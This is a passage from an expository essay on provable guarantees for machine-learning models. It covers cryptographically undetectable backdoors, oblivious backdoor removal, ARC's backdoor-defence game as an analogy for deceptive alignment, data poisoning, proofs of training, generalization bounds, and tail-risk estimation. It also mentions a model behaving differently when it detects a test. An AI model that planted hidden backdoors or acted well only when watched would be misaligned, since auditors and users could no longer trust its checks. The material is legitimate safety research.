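The bank's accuracy tests, attempts to break the model and statistical analysis of the weights will therefore give practically the same results for both models, as long as they run in feasible time. Certification is limited for the same reason. If an efficient certifier never approves a network in which small changes to the input can flip every decision, it must also reject almost every honest network from the same training procedure. Otherwise, its verdicts could be used to tell the two kinds of network apart.

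The white-box theorem covers only networks with a single layer whose weights come from a known random distribution, as *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out. That paper extends the approach to pre-trained image classifiers. Another weakness is that, in the cosine construction, people without the key can find changes at least as powerful as those the key provides. Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed this out to Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, who describe it in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026).

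The construction by Bogdanov and colleagues works for deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers to m. The later layers must neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. The trainer generates the matrix together with a secret vector z, chosen so that x and x + z produce almost the same output for every x. The input x + z is an invariance-based adversarial example, like the X-ray in which painting over a crack left the label unchanged. The distributions of honest and backdoored networks differ by about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If the first layer compresses 10,000 numbers to 100, even a test with unlimited computing power accepts the two kinds of network at rates that differ by at most about 10 percentage points.

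Honestly trained networks of this kind also contain such vectors, so the claim "no such z exists" is false even for them. An exhaustive search would find such a z, but under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient algorithm can. The dishonest trainer differs from an honest one only in knowing a z. As with the maintenance password, the object can be the same, and whether it has a backdoor depends on what somebody knows about it. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest an honest use, in which a company reveals z to prove that it trained the model.

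### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proposes removing backdoors without first detecting them, much as people wash their hands without checking for germs. The idea goes back to work in the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors. In a simple case, the true answers follow a linear rule, f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r), with arithmetic that wraps around like a clock's. An attacker supplies a model M that is wrong on 1% of inputs, including a particular input x*.

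The user picks a random r and computes M(x* + r) − M(r). Each of these two inputs is equally likely to be any possible input, so each has a 1% chance of being one that the attacker corrupted. The result is therefore right at least 98% of the time, whichever x* the attacker chose. Taking a majority vote over five random choices of r reduces the chance of error to below 1 in 10,000, without revealing whether M had a backdoor.

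This guarantee requires nothing of the model except accuracy, which the user can test, but it does depend on the task. Goldwasser and colleagues prove versions of it for tasks whose true answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or one of a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. Nobody knows a comparable rule for deciding whether a photograph shows a car.

Another method adds random noise to the input x* and averages the answers. It requires only that the true answers change gradually as the input changes. It fails if the attacker can make changes larger than the noise, or has corrupted every input near x*.

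### Checking one input at a time

A defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to tell when somebody is using it. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, study this with a game. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, call a class F of yes-or-no functions "defendable" if the defender can win it with high probability:

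1. The attacker chooses a function f from F and a distribution of inputs.
2. A random draw from that distribution picks the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker chooses a function f* from F that disagrees with f on x* but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to say which.

Defence is possible because the trigger is drawn at random. If attackers could choose the trigger, they could take two functions that differ on one input and call either one the original, and a defender could only guess which one had the backdoor.

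With unlimited computing power, the defender can almost always win if and only if ε is small compared with 1/d. Here d is the VC dimension of F, the largest number of inputs on which functions in F can give every possible combination of answers. To win, the defender trains a new function on the received function's answers to random inputs, repeats this with new inputs, and takes a majority vote of the trained functions on the input in question. The defender flags that input if the received function disagrees with the majority.

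Suppose d is 100, ε is one in a million and m is 100,000. A sample then has at most a 10% chance of including an input where f and f* disagree, so most of the fresh functions are learned only from answers that f would also have given. The best learning method has an error rate of at most d/m, or 0.1%, on a new random input, so the vote usually gives f's answer on x*.

That learning method can take exponential time. If F has an efficient learning method, the defence is efficient too. But Christiano and colleagues prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence exists if F contains all polynomial-size circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks. The attacker changes the circuit's output on a single input, then scrambles the circuit so that an efficient defender can do barely better than random guessing.

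Defence can also be much easier than learning. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, only one in 2²¹ reaches a given leaf 21 questions deep. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most one input in 2,000 therefore reaches a leaf at least that deep. A backdoor that affects at most one input in four trillion needs a deep leaf in either the original tree or the altered one. A random trigger rarely reaches a deep leaf in the original tree, so it usually reaches one in the altered tree. So the defender only has to run the input through the given tree once and flag it if its leaf is deep.

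ARC's researchers want to use such results against deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well only while it seems to be in training. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* acknowledges that the trigger would then depend on the model's own reasoning, so it wouldn't be random. Training a fresh model might also reproduce the problem. In their work on removal, Goldwasser and colleagues let the attacker choose x* but not the true answers. Each defence relies on something that the attacker can't choose. ARC also notes that in the circuit construction, a defender with the attacker's secret key could easily spot the trigger, so information about how a model was produced may make detection feasible.

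### Proving how the model was trained

Instead of proving something about the finished weights, a company can prove how it produced them. It first publishes commitments, short codes that fix a file without revealing its contents. It then proves a statement of this form:

I know data D and random numbers r that match these commitments, and Train(D, r) produces the committed weights.

*ZKBoost* (2026) gives a definition of this kind for XGBoost, which builds models out of many decision trees. The proof is zero-knowledge, meaning it reveals nothing about the data or the model beyond the truth of the statement. The statement is exact, unlike "no backdoor". The verifier needs far less computing power than the trainer.

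The proof must also cover how the random numbers r were chosen. In the cosine example, Snoogle could prove that it ran the right program on the right data and still deliver a backdoored classifier. The bank can prevent this by supplying r itself, or by having several servers generate r jointly so that one honest server is enough.

The proof is equally valid if the data is poisoned. *OPEN-1B* (2026) notes that a few data points can be enough to add a backdoor. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that such a backdoor is at least easier to reconstruct. If the rule that defines the triggers enters training only through the labels of the poisoned examples, the model learns the rule from those examples, and a defender with as many labelled examples can recover it by running the same training.

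Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Attacker and defender both succeeded when the secret was a single position in the input, but neither did better than chance when the rule rested on a hard cryptographic problem. The defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, so somebody may have to discover the attack first.

Computing time is the main obstacle to these proofs. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system, Kaizen, needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image classifier. At that rate, a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years to prove. The paper proposes a faster alternative for language models, in which the company commits to the finished weights, an auditor then chooses some texts, and the company proves what score the model gets on them. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving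 the operations covered so far takes 131 seconds, and checking the proof takes less than half a second.

This prevents the company from tuning the model to the test or swapping it for another. But it proves only a test result, so it is of little use against an undetectable backdoor, the attack that motivates the more demanding proof. Such a backdoor doesn't affect any test result that an auditor without the key could obtain.

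A company willing to publish everything does not need cryptographic proofs of each training step. *OPEN-1B* released the data, the recipe and every operation of the training run in a form that others can recompute exactly, which allows many volunteers to check a few steps each. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes tamper-evident records that let a verifier check whether a given example was in the training data. With such records, an auditor of a published dataset can at least be sure that it is the data the company used.

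### What a stronger prover can prove

Proving that a backdoor exists is easy for somebody who knows the trigger. The prover reveals it, and the verifier runs the program. For the claim that there is no backdoor, the answer depends on which version the verifier asks for:

| Claim | What people must settle first | Can a strong, untrusted prover prove it? |
|---|---|---|
| P gives the same output as R for every input | The whole of R | Yes, if it is true, with an ordinary machine-checked proof |
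| No input leads P to a listed bad state | The list | Yes, for programs designed with such a proof in mind |
| These weights come from this program, data and randomness | Which programs, data and sources of randomness to accept | Yes in principle, but the cost is too high for large models |
| No secret z exists for a network of the kind Bogdanov and colleagues describe | How close two outputs must be to count as a collision | No, because it is false even for honest networks |
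| Nobody inserted a backdoor on purpose | What counts as a purpose | No, because it is a fact about a person |

A strong prover could in principle also help the defender in ARC's game. The defender would collect trusted answers from the original function on random inputs. The prover would then compute what share of the circuits that fit those answers agree with the suspect model on the input in question. An interactive proof would let a weak verifier check that count. But no real computer could go through that many circuits, so this has no practical use yet.

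For ordinary software, whoever writes the proof can also write the program. The owner of the server can write R and ask an untrusted AI system for a new login routine, with a proof that it matches R on every input. She then doesn't have to search the old routine for tricks. If the proof covers the binary, the new routine can't accept a maintenance password that R doesn't allow, even if the AI system tried to add one. If she also cares about timing or network traffic, she has to include them in R.

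## What would it mean to prove that a model generalizes?

Nobody can write a reference specification for a network that looks for fractures in X-rays, the way a server's owner can for her login routine. Statisticians can still define what it means for the network to do well on new cases, because their definition takes the correct answers as given and doesn't need a rule that produces them.

Let D be a probability distribution over pairs (x, y), where x is an input, such as an X-ray, and y is its correct answer. The true error of a model h is the probability that it is wrong on a random pair from D:

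R(h) = P(h(x) ≠ y).

The sample error, R̂(h), is the share of n known examples that the model gets wrong. We can count it directly, but the true error also depends on unseen cases. To connect the two, the theory assumes that the n examples and all future cases are independent draws from the same distribution D. Ten thousand X-rays of 50 patients would violate this assumption, because X-rays of the same person resemble each other.

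The difference R(h) − R̂(h) is the generalization gap. A small gap doesn't make a model good, because a classifier that flips a coin does equally badly on old and new cases. A useful claim has the form "R(h) is at most 5%", and proving it requires both a low sample error and a bound on the gap.

### One fixed model and 10,000 examples

Suppose somebody tests a finished model on n examples that played no part in its training. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, gives

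P(|R(h) − R̂(h)| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²).

For 95% confidence, the right-hand side has to equal 0.05. With n = 10,000, this makes t = √(ln 40/20,000) = 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. If the model gets 500 of the examples wrong, its true error is between 3.6% and 6.4%. The bound applies equally to networks of any size, because the number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula. However, it is too coarse to measure failures that happen once in a million cases.

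The inequality holds for every D, so nobody has to write D down. In the same way, a proof that a program withstands every possible message covers messages from servers nobody has seen. A proof checker can check the inequality and the arithmetic.

The 95% describes the sampling, not the model. If 1,000 laboratories each ran such a test, about 50 might get a result that is off by more than 1.4 points, and no laboratory could prove that it wasn't one of them.

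The model also has to be fixed before the test. If a developer tries 1,000 models on the same 10,000 examples and keeps the best, its score may be partly due to luck. The usual correction is to divide the permitted 5% chance of error equally among the 1,000 models. The margin then grows to √(ln(40,000)/20,000), or 2.3 percentage points, and holds for all 1,000 models at once.

### Counting every possible network

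Training is also a way of choosing a model by its score on examples, but from a vastly larger collection. A network with a million parameters of 32 bits each takes 32 million bits to write down, so there are 2^32,000,000 such networks. Dividing the 5% among N models gives, for all of them at once,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √((ln N + ln 20)/(2n)).

Here ln N is 32,000,000 × ln 2, or about 22.2 million. If the developer used 50,000 examples to choose the network, the square root is √(22.2 million/100,000), or about 14.9. The theorem is correct but vacuous, because an error rate can't exceed 1. Reducing the square root to 0.1, or 10 percentage points, would take about 1.1 billion examples.

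Real networks of this size do far better than the bound guarantees. For a long time, the natural explanation was that the count is too crude and the networks can't represent that many different rules.

### Random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this explanation by training networks on CIFAR-10 photographs with random labels, which had no relationship to the pictures for the networks to learn. With the real labels, a version of the Inception network with 1.65 million parameters classified all the training pictures and 86% of new ones correctly. With random labels, it again matched every training label, but classified only 10% of new pictures correctly, the same as guessing.

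The network, the training method and the number of examples were the same in both runs, yet the gap was 14 points with real labels and 90 with random ones. A bound that depends only on those three things has to allow for a 90-point gap, so it is almost useless for the real labels. The restrictions that developers add to discourage memorizing did not explain the difference. They improved the results on real labels by a few points, but Inception still did well without them. Even with them, it could fit most of the random labels on the larger ImageNet collection.

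Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on n examples of d numbers each. For 50,000 pictures of 3,072 numbers each, that is 103,072 parameters. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still describes the puzzle as why the learning algorithm generalizes well even though the class of models is not simple.

### Where uniform convergence fails

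A uniform convergence bound guarantees that sample error and true error are close for every model in a class at once, as in the counting argument. After the random-label experiment, researchers hoped to make such bounds useful by restricting the class to the models that training actually produces. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, proved that this approach can fail even when every model in the class has low true error.

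In their simplest example, each input has a short part, the signal, that reveals the label y, which is +1 or −1, and a long part that is noise. Training multiplies each example by its label and adds the results to the weights, so the weights contain the signal and a trace of every example's noise. The predicted label is the sign of the output. On a new input, the signal contributes 4y to the output. With 1,000 examples and a million noise numbers per input, the noise typically contributes about 1 in either direction, so the classifier is wrong on fewer than one new input in 10,000.

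On a training example, the trace of that example's own noise adds about 32y to the classifier's output. Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example changes the output to about 4y − 32y = −28y, so the same classifier gets all of them wrong. Because the noise distribution is symmetric, the reversed dataset was as likely to be drawn as the real one. A uniform bound therefore has to cover this classifier on the reversed dataset, where its sample error is 100% and its true error is almost zero. This forces the bound close to 1, even though every classifier the method is likely to produce has a very low true error.

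Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a trained network with 100,000 hidden units. In some of their experiments, published bounds grew as the training set got larger, while the real error fell. Their theorem covers two-sided bounds, the kind existing techniques produce. They leave open whether uniform convergence works when developers restrict the weights during training.

In the example, the problem is easy to avoid by deleting the noise from the weights, which leaves a classifier with few parameters, a low error and a good bound. But the bound covers the altered classifier and not the original, and most of the progress since then has the same limitation.

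### Compression and PAC-Bayes bounds

The counting argument divides the 5% equally among all networks. It doesn't have to. Suppose somebody fixes a code for models before seeing the data, in such a way that no code word is the beginning of another. A model whose code word has L bits can then receive a share of 2^(−L), because these shares never add up to more than 1. The bound becomes

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √((L ln 2 + ln 20)/(2n)).

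The number of parameters has disappeared, and what matters is how briefly somebody can describe the trained model. For 50,000 examples:

| Length of the description | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|
| 32,000,000 bits | 14.9 |
| 100,000 bits | 0.83 |
| 10,000 bits | 0.26 |
| 1,000 bits | 0.08 |

This also explains the random-label case. A network that has memorized 50,000 random labels must encode them, so it has no short description, whereas a network that has learned a pattern may have one.

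PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") generalize the idea. Before seeing the data, the developer chooses a distribution P over models, called the prior, and after seeing the data ends up with a distribution Q. The term L ln 2 becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence from P to Q, which measures how far Q is from the prior. If Q puts all its probability on a single model with prior probability 2^(−L), the divergence is L ln 2 again. According to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025), Dziugaite and Roy used this method in 2017 to get a non-vacuous bound for a small network with randomized weights that reads handwritten digits.

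A good prior can make the bound much tighter. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) considers a developer who leaves a language model unchanged and searches for the best prompt. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows 50,000^100 prompts of 100 tokens. If the prior gives every prompt the same probability and the developer picks one using 500 examples, the bound on the gap is 1.04. But most of these prompts are gibberish. Under a prior that gives each token of a sensible prompt a probability of about 1/10, the bound for such a prompt falls to 0.48.

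### The numbers for language models

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that guesses evenly among 50,000 tokens has a loss of ln 50,000, or about 11 nats (units of natural logarithm), so a bound above that is vacuous.

Early generalization bounds for language models treated whole documents as the examples. Because there are far fewer documents than parameters, these bounds worked only for models so heavily compressed that they wrote ungrammatical text. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) instead counts each token as an example. With a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens, it obtains non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, in versions that store each parameter in a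 few bits. Because tokens in a text are not independent, the guarantee is narrower and covers only new continuations of contexts that occurred in the training text.

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) improves the mathematics and gives a typical calculation. With 20 training tokens per parameter and 3 bits per parameter, the gap is at most about 1.8 nats, so a model with a training loss of 2 nats has a guaranteed loss of at most 3.8. A loss of 2 nats is like guessing evenly among 7 tokens, and a loss of 3.8 is like guessing among 45. This guarantee is weak, but it is still far better than the loss of a model that has learned nothing, which is like guessing among 50,000.

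*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives much shorter descriptions. Its method trains a "student" model on text that the student generates and a stronger "teacher" selects. The description of the student only has to record the selections, which takes almost no bits where the two models already agree. The descriptions come to about one bit per parameter, which would reduce the gap in the calculation above to roughly 0.7 nats. The resulting bounds apply to the student, not the teacher. They get tighter as models grow, while those from the counting argument get looser.

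Other methods still give nearly vacuous bounds. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports a bound of 14.84 bits on the loss of GPT-2 Small. The measured loss is 7.37 bits, and guessing gives 15.62 bits.

Few users care about the average loss on the next token, so bounds on error rates are more useful. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. They could guarantee accuracy 9 to 51% above the original model's and within 6 to 11% of the compressed fine-tuned model's measured accuracy.

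Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, did the same for models that judge whether a chatbot's answer is safe. They kept an existing judge fixed and trained a small add-on for it. The smallest kind, LoRA-GT, can take as little as 80 bits before compression, less than this sentence. With 300,567 examples, the formula above allows such an add-on a gap of only 1 point. An ordinary add-on (LoRA) takes at least 800,000 bits, which allows a gap of 96 points. Their results for one judge with 8 billion parameters, using a somewhat sharper formula, were:

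| Add-on | Error on test examples | Guaranteed true error |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 14.1% | at most 100% |
| LoRA-XS | 16.8% | at most 22.5% |
| LoRA-GT | 16.2% | at most 16.9% |

The judge with the best guarantee makes more mistakes than the ordinary one. The base model counts as part of the prior, so its 8 billion parameters do not weaken the guarantee, but this holds only if its makers did not train it on the same examples.

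Testing on held-out data is usually a better way to certify one finished model. A developer who keeps 10,000 examples out of training gets a margin of error of 1.4 percentage points for any model, compressed or not. Lamb and colleagues reply that labelled safety data are often scarce and that their certificates let developers train on all of it. On one of their datasets, which has only 792 examples, LoRA-GT's guaranteed upper bounds on error are between 36% and 40%, while its test errors are between 14% and 20%. Holding out 200 examples would give a one-sided margin of 8.7 points. I therefore find these bounds more useful for explaining why large networks generalize than for certifying models.

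### The distribution nobody can write down

All these results hold for whichever D produced the examples. We can identify that D only by pointing to the sample, and a proof checker can't examine where a sample came from. "Future cases come from the same D" is therefore an assumption about the world, like "there is no internet connection" in the cybersecurity tests. Lamb and colleagues say their certificates need recomputing if anyone changes the chatbot whose answers the judge reads, its instructions, or the mix of prompts users send. Shai Ben-David, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, notes on his website that in many applications nobody can justify the assumption, since the distribution may change over time.

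Suppose a network that reads X-rays is wrong on 2% of adults and 30% of children. In a sample with 1% children, its error is about 2.3%, and a test with 10,000 examples will confirm this. In a hospital where 40% of the patients are children, the same network, with the same test result, is wrong 13.2% of the time.

A theorem can cover the new hospital if it includes a term for the difference. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, presents a bound by Ben-David and colleagues that, for a fixed model, comes down to:

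new error ≤ old error + change in the correct answers + distance between the inputs.

The distance is the largest difference, over all sets of inputs, between a set's probabilities in the two places. Here it is 39 points, so the bound is 2.3% + 39%, or about 41%, which is valid but three times too high. If the hospital also has a new scanner that leaves a faint mark on every picture, no picture from the old scanner could come from the new one. The distance is then 100 points and the bound is vacuous, even if the mark makes no difference to the network. Calculating the distance also requires knowing both distributions.

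Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) studied learners that have labelled examples from the old distribution but only unlabelled ones from the new. They proved that, even when each input has the same correct answer in both distributions, these learners are guaranteed to succeed only if the two sets of inputs are close and some model in the class does well on both.

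A simple example shows why closeness between the old and new cases matters. Imagine two worlds that agree on every old case and have opposite yes-or-no answers on every new one. The learner sees the same data in both worlds, so it produces the same model. The model's error rates on the new cases in the two worlds add up to 100%, so in at least one world it is wrong at least half the time. Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples a learner needs can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. However, most of these can be unlabelled examples from the new distribution, which are often easy to collect.

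Labelled examples from the new distribution solve the problem. Zhu and colleagues point out that if the model was chosen without using those examples, Hoeffding's bound applies again, with no penalty for description length. The hospital can label 10,000 of its own X-rays and estimate the model's error to within 1.4 points, and that estimate holds until the distribution changes again.

### Underspecification

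A bound on the true error over D can also hold for two models that behave very differently on other data. Suppose one network detects fractures from the bone, and another relies partly on a tag that the emergency department puts in the corner of its images. Both are wrong on 5% of cases from D, so the same bounds hold for both. In a hospital that doesn't use the tag, only the network that relies on the bone still works.

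In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out examples but differ in other ways that matter. They trained networks that differed only in the random numbers used at the start. The networks scored nearly the same on ordinary test pictures, but their scores varied much more on distorted pictures and, for networks that detect eye disease, on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data.

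"Does well on D" is therefore an incomplete specification, like "the output is in order" for a sorting program. The developer can add clauses, such as a maximum error for each type of camera, and test each with its own sample, but she can only add them for differences she has thought of.

### A prover with more data

A hospital can check on its own that a diagnostic rule is wrong 5% of the time. It is much harder to check that no other rule of the same kind would be wrong only 1% of the time, because testing one rule doesn't exclude all the others. An untrusted prover can help with this second check.

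Shafi Goldwasser, Guy Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff introduced PAC verification for this purpose, as described in *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024). A verifier with a few examples questions a prover who has many. If the prover is honest, the verifier very probably gets a rule whose true error is within ε of the lowest error achieved by any rule in a given class, and if the prover cheats, the verifier very probably either rejects or still gets such a rule.

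One of their three main results concerns rules that divide a line into intervals and answer "yes" on some of them. For this class, verifying takes roughly the square root of the number of examples needed for learning. The prover sends a summary of how the examples and their labels are distributed along the line. The verifier calculates from it the lowest error any such rule could have, and checks the summary against her own examples. Estimating the probabilities of 10,000 cells from scratch takes on the order of 10,000 examples, while checking probabilities supplied by someone else takes on the order of 100.

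The second protocol covers functions that are sums of a few simple wave-like patterns. The prover needs access to the label of any input it chooses, while the verifier needs only random examples. The third result is that for some classes of functions, verifying takes almost as many examples as learning.

Mutreja and Shafer extended the method in 2022 from learning to more general statistical algorithms, according to *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024). *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* gives protocols for further classes, including functions that depend on only k of their n inputs. For these functions, the number of examples the verifier needs depends on k and not on n. All these classes are far simpler than neural networks, and both parties' examples still have to come from the D that matters.

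### Compact proofs

The prover can also supply an explanation of how a network works. Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on very small transformers that read a few numbers and output the largest. Their main case uses four numbers from 0 to 63, which gives 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, equally likely inputs. Because D is known exactly, the accuracy is a definite number, and a theorem about it needs neither a sample nor a confidence level.

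One way to prove it is to run the network on all 16.8 million inputs. This would be impossible with 20 numbers instead of four, so the researchers looked for shorter proofs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method, which uses a program V that takes the network's weights and an explanation and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. If V has been proved sound, the explanation can come from anyone, because a wrong one only leads to a low bound.

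For these transformers, the explanation is that the network gives the most attention weight to the largest number and copies it to the output. V can therefore group the inputs by their largest number and its closest rivals, and check only the worst case in each group. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on networks from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds.

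The main obstacle is what "Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" calls structureless errors. An explanation of a model never accounts for every digit of its weights, and a proof has to assume that the leftovers all push in the harmful direction. If there are 1,000 leftover terms of size 0.01 with random signs, their sum is typically about 0.3, but the proof has to allow for 10. In deeper networks, these allowances compound from layer to layer. The paper suggests settling for arguments about the typical case, which would not be proofs.

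Wu and colleagues applied the method in 2024 to networks that combine two elements of a finite group, such as two ways of shuffling five cards. Their program ran about three times as fast as one that tries every input, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. When they used only the explanations that earlier researchers had given for such networks, every accuracy bound was vacuous.

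## Can a bound on probability replace a yes-or-no claim?

A generalization bound allows a model to be wrong sometimes and limits how often. A safety claim can take the same form, with "the probability that the system reaches a bad state is at most p" replacing "the system never reaches a bad state". Such probabilistic specifications are meant for systems whose behaviour is partly random.

The claim that a language model will never produce a given sentence is usually false. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability above zero, and the software draws one at random, so any sentence has some chance of appearing. Dropping the least likely tokens before each draw makes some sentences impossible, but not necessarily the harmful ones.

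Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured the effect on 313 harmful requests. They took one answer from each model by always choosing the likeliest next token, and then drew 10,000 random answers to the same request:

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
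| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A language model judged the answers, so some of these may be false alarms. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would have at least one harmless answer flagged as harmful. Judging by the figure for Olmo-3-7B, false alarms seem to be rarer than that, at least on that model's answers.

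### Exact answers from a known model

Logicians write such claims in probabilistic temporal logic, which adds probabilities to formulas like the one Seshia used for the braking system. F means "at some point", U means "until" and ¬ means "not":

| Formula | Read aloud |
|---|---|
| P≤0.01 [ F bad ] | The probability of ever reaching a bad state is at most 1% |
| P≤0.01 [ F≤100 bad ] | The probability of reaching a bad state within 100 steps is at most 1% |
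| P≥0.99 [ ¬bad U done ] | With probability at least 99%, the system finishes its task without reaching a bad state first |

The last formula also excludes a system that stays safe by doing nothing.

A program called a probabilistic model checker can determine whether such a formula holds, provided that somebody supplies the probabilities. Suppose that at each step an agent finishes its task with probability 10%, reaches a bad state with probability 0.1%, and otherwise carries on. Let x be the probability that it ever reaches a bad state. This can happen now or later, so

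x = 0.001 + 0.899x,

which gives x = 0.001/0.101, or 0.99%. The first formula in the table holds. Model checkers solve the same kind of equation for systems with millions of states. If the agent has choices that nobody can predict, they assume the worst choice each time.

The answer is exact only for the stated probabilities. If the chance of a bad step is 0.12% instead of 0.1%, x rises to 1.19% and the formula is false. Engineers can measure how often a network loses a message, but nobody has reliable probabilities for an office assistant's mistakes.

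A language model's output is an exception. Anyone with the weights can compute the probability of each next token, so the responses to one prompt form a known probabilistic system whose states are the texts written so far. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that system includes about 10^601 possible responses of 128 tokens.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes sound bounds by exploring only part of this tree. Suppose the responses examined have a total probability of 97%, and the harmful ones among them have a total probability of 0.5%. The probability of harm then lies between 0.5% and 3.5%, because the unexamined 3% might all be harmful. The method certified as risky up to 7.6 times as many prompts as a sampling-based verifier did. It should work best when a few responses carry most of the probability. In free text, the probability is spread over many responses.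 For example, if the most likely token has a 90% chance at each of 100 steps, the most likely whole response has a probability of only 0.003%.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) computes a lower bound by searching the tree for harmful responses and adding up their probabilities. For one prompt to a model with 3 billion parameters, a search limited to 1,000 tokens gave a lower bound of about 4 in 10 million. Random sampling with the same budget found nothing harmful and gave an upper bound of 5.2%, more than 100,000 times the lower bound. A lower bound can show that a model is too risky to release, but not that it is safe enough. In three of the four experiments, a response counted as harmful if it contained one of three listed terms, a definition that is exact but far from what people mean by the word.

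### The rule of three

Upper bounds usually come from sampling. If a system fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np). This falls to 5% when np = ln 20, which is about 3. After n trials without a failure, one can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. Showing with the same confidence that a rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure.

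*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives a looser version, in which a car that drives a million miles without intervention probably has a failure rate below one in a million miles. A car with a rate of exactly one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of driving that far without one, so the evidence is weaker than it sounds. The paper warns that the inference could stop holding if, for example, other drivers became more aggressive around automated cars.

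A single failure in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n. If the developer then fixes the fault, the system is a new one, and strictly speaking the count of trials starts again from zero.

Reliability engineers have long known that testing alone can't show that a system meets the strictest reliability standards. Aviation regulators expect catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Confirming that by the rule of three requires three billion hours without a failure, which would take a thousand copies running day and night 342 years.

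Chatbots produce trials much faster, but the same limit applies to them. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company replaces the last answer in recent real conversations with one written by a new model. Across several releases, OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations. Its predicted rates of undesired behaviour were typically off by a factor of 1.5, and the largest errors were about tenfold. The company doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages, a rate that would still produce 5,000 cases in a billion messages.

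The trials also have to resemble real use, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, but almost all tasks in traditional evaluations. Users may also change once a more capable model is available.

Even a proven failure rate of one in a million means about a thousand failures in a billion actions. Whether that is acceptable depends on what each failure does and whether the failures are independent. Copies of one model share their flaws, so the same average rate could mean a thousand scattered failures or a thousand copies failing at once.

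An agent's actions are usually not independent trials. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) excludes agents whose tasks depend on each other through memory or tools, because its reliability formula assumes that each task starts fresh.

Finally, the trials need a judge to detect failures. If the judge misses half of all harmful answers, three million trials without an alarm show only that the failure rate is below two in a million, rather than one in a million. If it raises a false alarm once in 10,000 harmless answers, three million trials will leave people with about 300 flagged answers to read to find out whether any failure was real.

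### Events too rare to sample

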